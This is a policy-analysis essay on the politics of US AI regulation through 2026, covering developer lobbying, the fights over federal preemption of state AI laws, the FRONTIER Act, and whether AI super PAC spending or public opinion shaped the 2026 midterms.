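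These estimates are very uncertain, but they help measure how much Anthropic is giving up. So far, it has accepted fairly small delays on its own and asked for larger ones only if its competitors accept them too. The waiting game in the invented example would lead both a sincere company and one that mainly wanted good publicity to behave this way.

Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, had already reported in October that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. An industry that asks for regulation therefore may not get it. Stigler's bargain between companies and politicians breaks down if politicians lose votes by openly doing what an unpopular industry wants.

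### Which pattern fits

AI companies came closest to uniting in the fight over SB 1047, though even then Musk supported the bill and Anthropic helped rewrite it. Trade groups and investors have been much more consistent than developers, opposing SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act even though the exemptions grew and the duties shrank. One likely reason is that a trade group has to satisfy members who build, sell and use AI, and most of them can agree to oppose new state rules.

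SB 53 and the October draft partly fit the idea that leading companies seek rules to suit themselves. In both cases, developers favoured rules that were close to what they already did or that left officials with little power over them. There is much less evidence that they sought rules to destroy smaller competitors. Anthropic supported a bill that exempted those competitors, and Clark cited their interests when objecting to the RAISE Act.

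The 2026 appeals are best explained by each company wanting limits that bind all its rivals. This also explains why developers that opposed a state law in 2024 asked for national limits two years later. A state law may bind a developer without binding every competitor it fears, especially those abroad, and by 2026 developers saw much more danger in moving too fast. A less flattering explanation is that they expected stricter laws anyway and wanted to influence them. Hashim thought in October that stronger state laws were imminent, and some members of Congress were proposing to ban superintelligence outright.

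The two explanations predict different behaviour once there is a bill to vote on. A company that wants rules to bind everyone would lobby for licensed evaluators and a real power to block models, including its own, while one that wants to avoid something worse would praise the bill in public and work to remove those provisions. Outsiders cannot yet tell which companies would do the latter, because lobbying reports often leave out a company's position and Anthropic is the only one of the four whose draft legislation has leaked. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI may have privately asked for stronger or weaker rules than Anthropic did.

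## The fight over whether federal law should override state AI laws

By December 2026, supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws had been trying to get one through Congress for a year and a half, and every attempt had failed. Yet such a ban looks like client politics, since a few companies would gain a lot and most of the people who would lose protection do not know the laws exist. Wilson's scheme suggests that the industry can expect to get the ban if it can avoid publicity.

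### The moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill of more than a thousand pages. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, and Congress would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing", as Bullock puts it in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). At first the plan drew little attention, a condition on which client politics depends. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, later said she had voted for it without knowing about the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

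In the Senate, a budget bill needs a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but each provision has to affect federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the commerce committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. By then the plan had attracted attention, and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had come out against it.

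On 29 June, Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. The moratorium would last five years and spare laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics objected that companies would use that phrase to challenge the laws the exemption was meant to protect. Blackburn dropped the compromise a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the moratorium. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

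That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly lost. Blackburn's change of position was probably decisive. Republicans had 53 seats and could lose only three votes on the budget bill, and three of their senators ended up opposing the bill for other reasons. Party leaders could not risk the rest of their programme for a provision that several more of their members disliked.

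### Who opposed it

The groups that fought the moratorium had different reasons for doing so.

| Group | What it had at stake | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| State officials of both parties | Their power to write and enforce AI laws | 40 attorneys general, 260 state legislators and 17 Republican governors signed letters |
| Child-safety groups | Laws on chatbots and social media | Common Sense Media and parents' groups lobbied senators |
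| Unions | Limits on automated hiring and firing, and on driverless trucks | The AFL-CIO and the Teamsters opposed it |
| Musicians | Laws against AI copies of their voices | Pressed for exemptions, then for removal |
| Populist conservatives | States' rights, and a check on large technology companies | Steve Bannon campaigned against it, as did Hawley |
| AI safety groups | State frontier safety bills, then pending in California and New York | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode campaigned against it |

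For most of these groups, the cost was concentrated. An attorney general who can no longer sue AI companies loses part of the job. Attorneys general, governors and legislators also already belong to national associations that can produce a joint letter within days. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations, so Nashville's musicians had something definite to lose and a senator who needed their goodwill. The fight over the moratorium therefore became interest-group politics once its opponents heard about it. The moratorium also united them, because a ban on nearly all state AI laws threatened each group's favourite law at once.

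Democrats opposed the moratorium but lacked the votes to remove it, so the opponents who mattered most were those whom Republican senators listened to, such as Republican governors, conservative activists and parents. AI safety groups represented few voters and might well have lost if they had been the only opponents.

### Trying without Congress

Supporters of preemption next tried to use the defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the bill. Thirty-six attorneys general and some Republicans objected, and in early December the majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the bill would not include it.

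Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December. An executive order gives instructions to federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, so this one worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order directed officials to draft a federal law as well but, apparently because of what had happened in July, directed them not to propose overriding state protections for children.

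The White House published its framework for that law on 20 March 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Congress did not pass one. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that had objected to each of these steps, replied that the commission had no power to preempt state laws.

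The AI industry lost 99 to 1 in the Senate but got much of what it wanted in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law, which regulated AI used in decisions such as hiring. Before any court had ruled, the legislature replaced it with a milder law based on notifying people, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

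The technology industry failed to stop a broad AI bill, SB 5, in Connecticut in 2026. Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had helped to stop broad AI bills there in 2024 and 2025, so the technology trade group CCIA had reason to hope that he would stop this one. CCIA opposed the bill at a hearing in March and asked Lamont to veto it on 7 May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". He signed it anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports. CCIA needed to persuade only one person, who had been sympathetic before, but a governor has little reason to accept its argument because he answers to the residents of his own state, and the costs of fragmentation fall on companies that operate nationwide.

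### The bargain of June 2026

The moratorium had offered the states' defenders nothing in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported it, spent months looking for a Democrat who would back preemption as part of a larger deal, and found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock, Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, persuaded her. On 4 June, Obernolte, Trahan and two more members from each party released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

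Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and licensed outside bodies would audit the developers. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, and make it something like a regulator.

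In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. These included the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI risks cross state lines and that only a bipartisan law would last. Bullock thought the federal side offered more than it seemed to. Illinois, for example, requires audits but has given no agency clear authority to write rules for them, whereas the Commerce Department could set standards for auditors and take away their licences.

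On paper, the draft spared state laws on how people use or deploy AI, but Bullock doubted that courts would read it so narrowly. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. Similarly, a state law may be written to regulate whoever operates a chatbot, but if the operator can comply only by having the model retrained, a court may decide that the law regulates development. Bullock thought the draft might therefore override child-safety laws such as Idaho's, and would certainly block many laws that states had yet to write. He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed it.

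Most of the old alliance rejected the deal immediately. The AFL-CIO, the American Civil Liberties Union and ARI opposed the preemption clause, and the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). ARI had begun running advertisements in Trahan's state before the text was released. The teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the deal a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the attention to catastrophic risk but did not think it justified stopping states from acting.

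The draft also failed to win over the expected supporters of preemption. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that the audits could expose trade secrets. Scalise still favoured preemption but wanted to wait for a bill from the House energy and commerce committee. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". OpenAI was more receptive to preemption in general. Two days before the draft appeared, it had proposed a "reverse federalism" in which Congress would copy recent state laws into federal law, as Khan (2026) describes in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

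### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It kept the draft's sections on frontier safety and dropped those on subjects such as schools and the workforce. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes three levels of duties.

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the risks of each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
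- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, counted over three years, must also follow a public safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verifier, who may examine its unredacted records at any time.

The fines are much larger than those in state law. A violation that lasts 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, while New York's RAISE Act allows at most $1 million for a first violation. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for 90 days at a time. The developer could demand a hearing, but the government could act without a judge's permission, which the draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have required.

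In return, developers would be free from new state duties concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. The emergency procedure would also become the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. This second benefit has attracted less attention than preemption, but it may be very valuable to developers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Competitors that saw this happen have a reason to want deadlines, written findings and a right of appeal. Trucking companies were in a similar position in 1980, when regulators were already acting against them and a statute offered some protection.

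The new bill came close to what Bullock had called one-to-one preemption, in which Congress overrides state rules on a subject only if it sets federal rules on that subject. It preserved state laws protecting children, state laws on the use of AI, and general state laws such as those against fraud. Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that supported the bill, but CCIA was not among them.

The bill also had weaknesses that the June draft did not. Its preemption no longer expired after three years, and it dropped the protections for whistleblowers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique of the bill, adds that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a technology group persuaded a court that forcing companies to publish safety reports violated their freedom of speech, the court could strike down the duties but leave the ban on state rules in place. Developers would then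 get preemption without giving anything in return. Adding one sentence to end the preemption if the duties ended could fix this.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

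It may be hard to decide which laws are stricter. If the final federal deadline for reporting serious incidents were a week, New York's law would be stricter on reporting, because its deadline is 72 hours, but weaker on penalties, because its fines are much lower. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. The second approach would leave developers facing the strictest part of each.

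A federal floor gives the states' defenders nearly everything they asked for and the industry little of what it was going to get. A developer that already complies with California's and New York's laws would gain a federal regulator, larger fines and no relief from the next state law. It might still like the emergency procedure, or want less careful rivals held to the same minimum. Trade groups that have campaigned for one national rulebook have much less reason to support a floor.

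### Why the alliance could block but not build

Leicht's argument that the alliance was too broad to negotiate fits what happened in June, and simple arithmetic shows why. If six groups would each accept four out of five compromises, and their preferences are unrelated, all six would accept only about 26 per cent of them. With twelve such groups, the share falls to about 7 per cent. Real groups agree more often because their interests overlap, but each new member still makes a joint proposal harder to find. Opposing a bill is easier because each group can do it for its own reason.

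The objections to the June draft could not all be met at once. Weaker audits would have pleased NetChoice and driven away the safety groups. Without preemption, Roy and the unions would have objected less, but Scalise and most of the industry would have lost interest. Ted Lieu, a leader of the Democratic commission, said that he agreed with Trahan on the urgency but that "you have to build a consensus". The commission had no bill of its own but had promised to propose a framework by the end of the year.

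Blocking also hurt some members of the alliance less than others. States kept legislating while Congress did nothing. By CCIA's count, they had considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 alone and passed more than a tenth. A child-safety group could therefore get much of what it wanted without a federal law. But if Bullock is right that only the federal government has the expertise and legal power to supervise frontier developers, a group worried about catastrophic risk needed one. Defeating the June draft left that group without a federal regulator for at least another half-year.

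The delay did improve the offer. Within six months, it went from a ban on state rules for developing AI to a ban limited to three subjects, and then to a federal minimum that states could exceed. The safety groups had counted on this, and so far they have been right about the direction. But the stronger bill may not pass, just as the weaker one probably would not have.

### Opposition, gridlock or overreach

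Organised opposition is the most obvious explanation for the industry's defeats, and it fits the moratorium well. The moratorium needed only a simple majority in a Republican-controlled Senate, but enough Republicans turned against it to defeat it. Connecticut's SB 5 is weaker evidence for this explanation, because Lamont may have won changes to the bill before he signed it.

Another possibility is that preemption failed because Congress passes hardly anything. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were still pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The only measure with a plausible chance before the elections was a "relatively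 toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Bills the industry disliked stalled along with bills it wanted. Gridlock explains the fate of the June draft and the FRONTIER Act better than opposition does, since neither came close to a vote that opponents could win. It does not explain why Congress passed the budget bill in July 2025 without the moratorium.

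The industry and its allies may also have asked for too much. If so, smaller requests should have done better.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | Federal safety duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | 10 years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | The same, with exemptions | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models | 3 years | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits |
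| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | The same, plus emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | No end date announced | Full text not yet published |

Narrower proposals did attract more support. No Democratic senator defended the moratorium, while three House Democrats sponsored the June draft and nine organisations praised the July bill. But the compromise with Blackburn lasted a day, and narrowing the ban again in 2026 did not win over the unions. Asking for too much probably did the most damage at the start. A narrow ban on state frontier safety rules in 2025 would have given musicians, parents and most governors little reason to object. The ten-year moratorium made all of them wary of preemption, and they were still wary when a more reasonable version arrived.

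Opposition therefore best explains the moratorium's defeat in 2025, and it was so strong in large part because the moratorium was so broad. In 2026, gridlock mattered more than opposition. Gridlock also benefits the industry, because it has kept strict federal safety rules from passing.

Democrats plan to introduce many AI bills when they take control of Congress, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) asks the next majority leader for a plan on the first day, including outside evaluation of AI models and perhaps a ban on systems that improve themselves. The letter does not mention preemption. The office puts the new Democratic majority at up to 56 senators, at least four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Democrats can now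 stop any bill that overrides the states, but they will need some Republican votes to pass a safety law of their own. The Republican leaders who have shown most interest in a federal AI law have wanted one mainly to override the states.

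## Whether public opinion outweighs campaign money

Groups devoted to AI policy first spent heavily in the elections that gave Democrats control of Congress. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts their spending at $72.3 million, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts it at $79 million.

Some observers expect campaign money to decide the fight over AI regulation because few people base their vote on AI, so politicians have more to fear from a rich industry than from voters. Others expect money to stop working once voters care about the issue, as Culpepper's work on salience suggests. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) predicted in March that voters would soon care about AI. Three months later, Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, still doubted that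 it was "a top priority for voters" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### Holding an opinion and voting on it

Americans had a poor opinion of AI well before the election. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of US adults surveyed from 17 to 23 February thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May, 65 per cent expected AI to decrease the number of jobs in the country and 18 per cent expected it to increase the number, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. In an NBC News poll from March, 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

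People can hold such opinions firmly and still vote based on other issues. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. Rogelberg reported in June that AI had gained more in importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th.

AI seemed to matter much more by election day, when 56 per cent of voters in an NBC exit poll that Gage cites called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can call several issues major while naming only one as the most important. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about 40 per cent of voters named the economy as the most important issue and about 30 per cent named the state of democracy, which leaves roughly 30 per cent for all other issues, including AI. The AP poll surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, so sampling error can't explain the difference.

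The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons largely unrelated to what the models can do. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

### Two networks and the crypto model

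Most of the AI money came through *super PACs*, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the first large network of AI super PACs, began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

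Public First started a few months later to oppose it. The network wants stronger safeguards and has fought preemption, although its leader, Brad Carson, would accept preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money be spent on educating the public, not on elections, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, since a nonprofit that receives money for education can use more of its other donations for politics.

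Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. They took this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake built up a huge fund, helped friendly candidates in both parties and attacked a few opponents. Its advertisements in the most important races avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024). Voters did not need to care about crypto as long as politicians knew who had paid for the advertisements. When Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of the industry, lost his seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of something else, usually the dollar. A new president who favoured crypto also supported the law, so it is hard to tell how much Fairshake's money contributed.

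Campaign money on AI differs from crypto money in that much of it comes from people who want stricter rules. By Gage's count, super PACs that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million in the 2026 elections, while those that favour stronger regulation spent $44.4 million. Olson's theory can explain both sides, since a single rich donor may care enough to pay for a campaign alone. Because both sides spent heavily, the midterms were not a simple contest between industry money and public opinion.

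### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), $21.3 million of this went towards helping or defeating one person, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a US House seat in New York. As a state legislator, he had helped write the RAISE Act. Leading the Future supported the weaker version that became law but spent about $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one. Public First and other groups that favoured regulation spent about $19 million to help him.

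Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 per cent of the vote. Leading the Future's main target had lost, but the result hardly helped the industry. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, and after his victory he promised not to take his "cues from either of you".

The attacks may even have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is an ally of Bores on AI policy, and the $19 million in friendly spending could also explain the rise. Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The race is better evidence that heavy spending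 draws attention to AI than that it wins votes for either side.

Advertising probably had more effect in less prominent primaries. In a crowded Republican contest in Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Chris Gober, who won the nomination (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In Illinois, by contrast, the AI and crypto industries spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

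### The general election

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculates that by late October, only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

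Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thinks AI companies underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and feared losing jobs. Sam Altman gave this explanation some support in October when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But a network that wants allies in both parties has another reason to avoid the races that decide who controls Congress, since spending in them would make it enemies whichever party won.

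The table lists some of the races in which AI or crypto groups spent heavily. The figures come mainly from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Main spending | Whom it was meant to help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | At least $4.1 million, AI (Leading the Future) | Darline Graham, Republican | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | $1 million, AI; $810,000, crypto | Mike Rogers, Republican | Lost |
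| Maine, Senate | $810,000, AI | Susan Collins, Republican | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000, AI (a group for stronger rules) | Don Davis, Democrat | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000, AI (Public First) | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Won |
| Ohio, Senate | $64 million, crypto | Jon Husted, Republican | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $13.5 million, crypto | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Won |
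| Wisconsin, 1st district | $1.9 million, crypto | Bryan Steil, Republican | Lost |

In Ohio, crypto groups spent more to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate than they had on any previous race, but he won. In South Carolina, which usually elects Republicans, Democrat Annie Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

The losing candidates in the table are all Republicans, and Republicans lost almost everywhere, so these results are weak evidence of a revolt against technology money. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes voters who were exhausted and exasperated by President Trump. Kansas, like South Carolina, usually elects Republicans, and a Democrat won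 its Senate seat too, although AI groups spent only $81,000 there. Republicans who had help from the other AI camp did no better. Public First's network spent $960,000 in a primary to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, who then lost in a district that his party had redrawn to win.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a backlash. The magazine had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters". That count means little unless it is compared with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts. If most of those Republicans were boosters too, views on AI may have made no difference to the results.

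The best evidence that public opinion can decide a vote comes from the local measures on data centres, nearly all of which went against the industry. Voters were choosing a policy and had no party label to follow.

### Why win rates mislead

Both sides boast about how often they win. After the midterms, a Fairshake spokesman said the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they had looked beforehand.

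| Type of race | Races | Fairshake's side won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 18 | 10 | 56% |
| Both | 92 | 84 | 91% |

Fairshake's side won 84 of 92 races, but a super PAC with no influence could do almost as well. If it gave a little money to 74 sure winners and picked a side in the other 18 races by coin toss, it would expect to win 83, or 90 per cent. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost.

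The AI networks' early records have the same problem. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, as had every candidate Public First supported except Bores. Kovacevich points out that AI super PACs usually back incumbents, who nearly always win.

Groups on the other side can mislead in the same way. Gage reports that two "AI populist" super PACs, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. In a year as good for Democrats as 2026, a group could get a perfect record just by opposing Republicans in close races.

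### What election results cannot show

Even in close races, comparing spending with results does not reveal the effect of the money, because donors choose where to spend it. Donations to likely winners make money look more effective than it is, while donations to candidates in trouble can make it look harmful. To try to avoid this problem, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied congressional races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that an extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, changed a candidate's vote share by at most about a third of a percentage point.

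Field experiments avoid the problem by choosing at random whom a campaign contacts. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman 2018) combined 49 of them and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in general elections was close to zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Most of these experiments tested visits, calls and letters, so they are weaker evidence about heavy television advertising. The findings fit the 2026 results, in which AI money seems to have helped an unknown candidate in a Texas primary more than a Republican senator in November.

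A super PAC may mainly influence politicians who never face its advertisements. Suppose 40 legislators are considering sponsoring a bill to require audits of AI developers, and a super PAC spends $8 million against one of them. If 20 of the others then decide to avoid the subject, the spending has succeeded even if the target wins. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future warned politicians against regulating without the industry's input, and Public First promised support to those who led the way.

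Nobody can count the bills that legislators were afraid to write, because there is no record of them. The visible cases suggest that the warning did not work very well. Lasher kept Bores's agenda after watching the campaign against Bores. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI money in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June and said he would keep working on the issue. Sherrod Brown's return may also make the crypto industry's threats less frightening. However, these cases only cover politicians who chose to fight, and it would be much harder to find those who gave up.

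### How well resources predict lobbying outcomes

Money can be spent on lobbying as well as on elections. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) examined lobbying in Washington between 1999 and 2002. They chose lobbyists at random, asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently, and followed the resulting 98 issues for up to four years. Policy stayed the same on about 60 per cent of them.

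Resources predicted outcomes only weakly. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won about half the time, and so did the side that spent more on lobbying. One reason is that rich and poor groups often work on the same side, so neither side has all the money. Another is that existing policy already reflects past advantages, and a rich group that wants to change it has to overcome the same inertia as anyone else. Having more senior officials as allies helped much more than having more resources.

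Inertia helps AI developers when Congress considers a safety rule, since no such federal law exists, but hurts them when they ask Congress to override state laws. The moratorium on state laws was defeated 99 to 1 despite the money behind it. The finding also helps explain why the networks want to elect friendly officials instead of only lobbying current ones.

The study's findings may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, the study sampled issues that lobbyists were already working on, so it left out proposals that money had kept off the agenda. Second, super PACs did not exist until 2010, and a group that can spend $8 million against one legislator may have more influence than the donors in the study had.

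### What the midterms do to each side's case

People who expect money to outweigh public opinion were largely right that few Americans vote mainly on AI, but they have more trouble explaining why money achieved so little. The industry's most expensive attempt to defeat an opponent ended with the election of someone who agreed with him, and the industry also lost the competitive general election race where it spent the most. The Democratic landslide makes the general election loss weak evidence against the influence of money. Leading the Future also avoided most other close races, so the midterms barely tested whether its money could win them, though its money might still decide an obscure primary.

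People who expect opinion to win can cite the donors' behaviour. One network had tens of millions of dollars left and chose not to spend most of it when control of Congress was at stake, and Altman admitted that the strategy was failing. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Republicans had long held all three, though the landslide also helped Democrats there.

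On balance, the midterms suggest that public opinion outweighs campaign money, but mainly on the subjects voters noticed. Politicians now have reason to think that being openly friendly with the AI industry will lose them votes. But a voter who is angry about a data centre probably has no view on who should license a developer's auditors. The new Congress could satisfy most of these voters by limiting data centres, without regulating frontier models.
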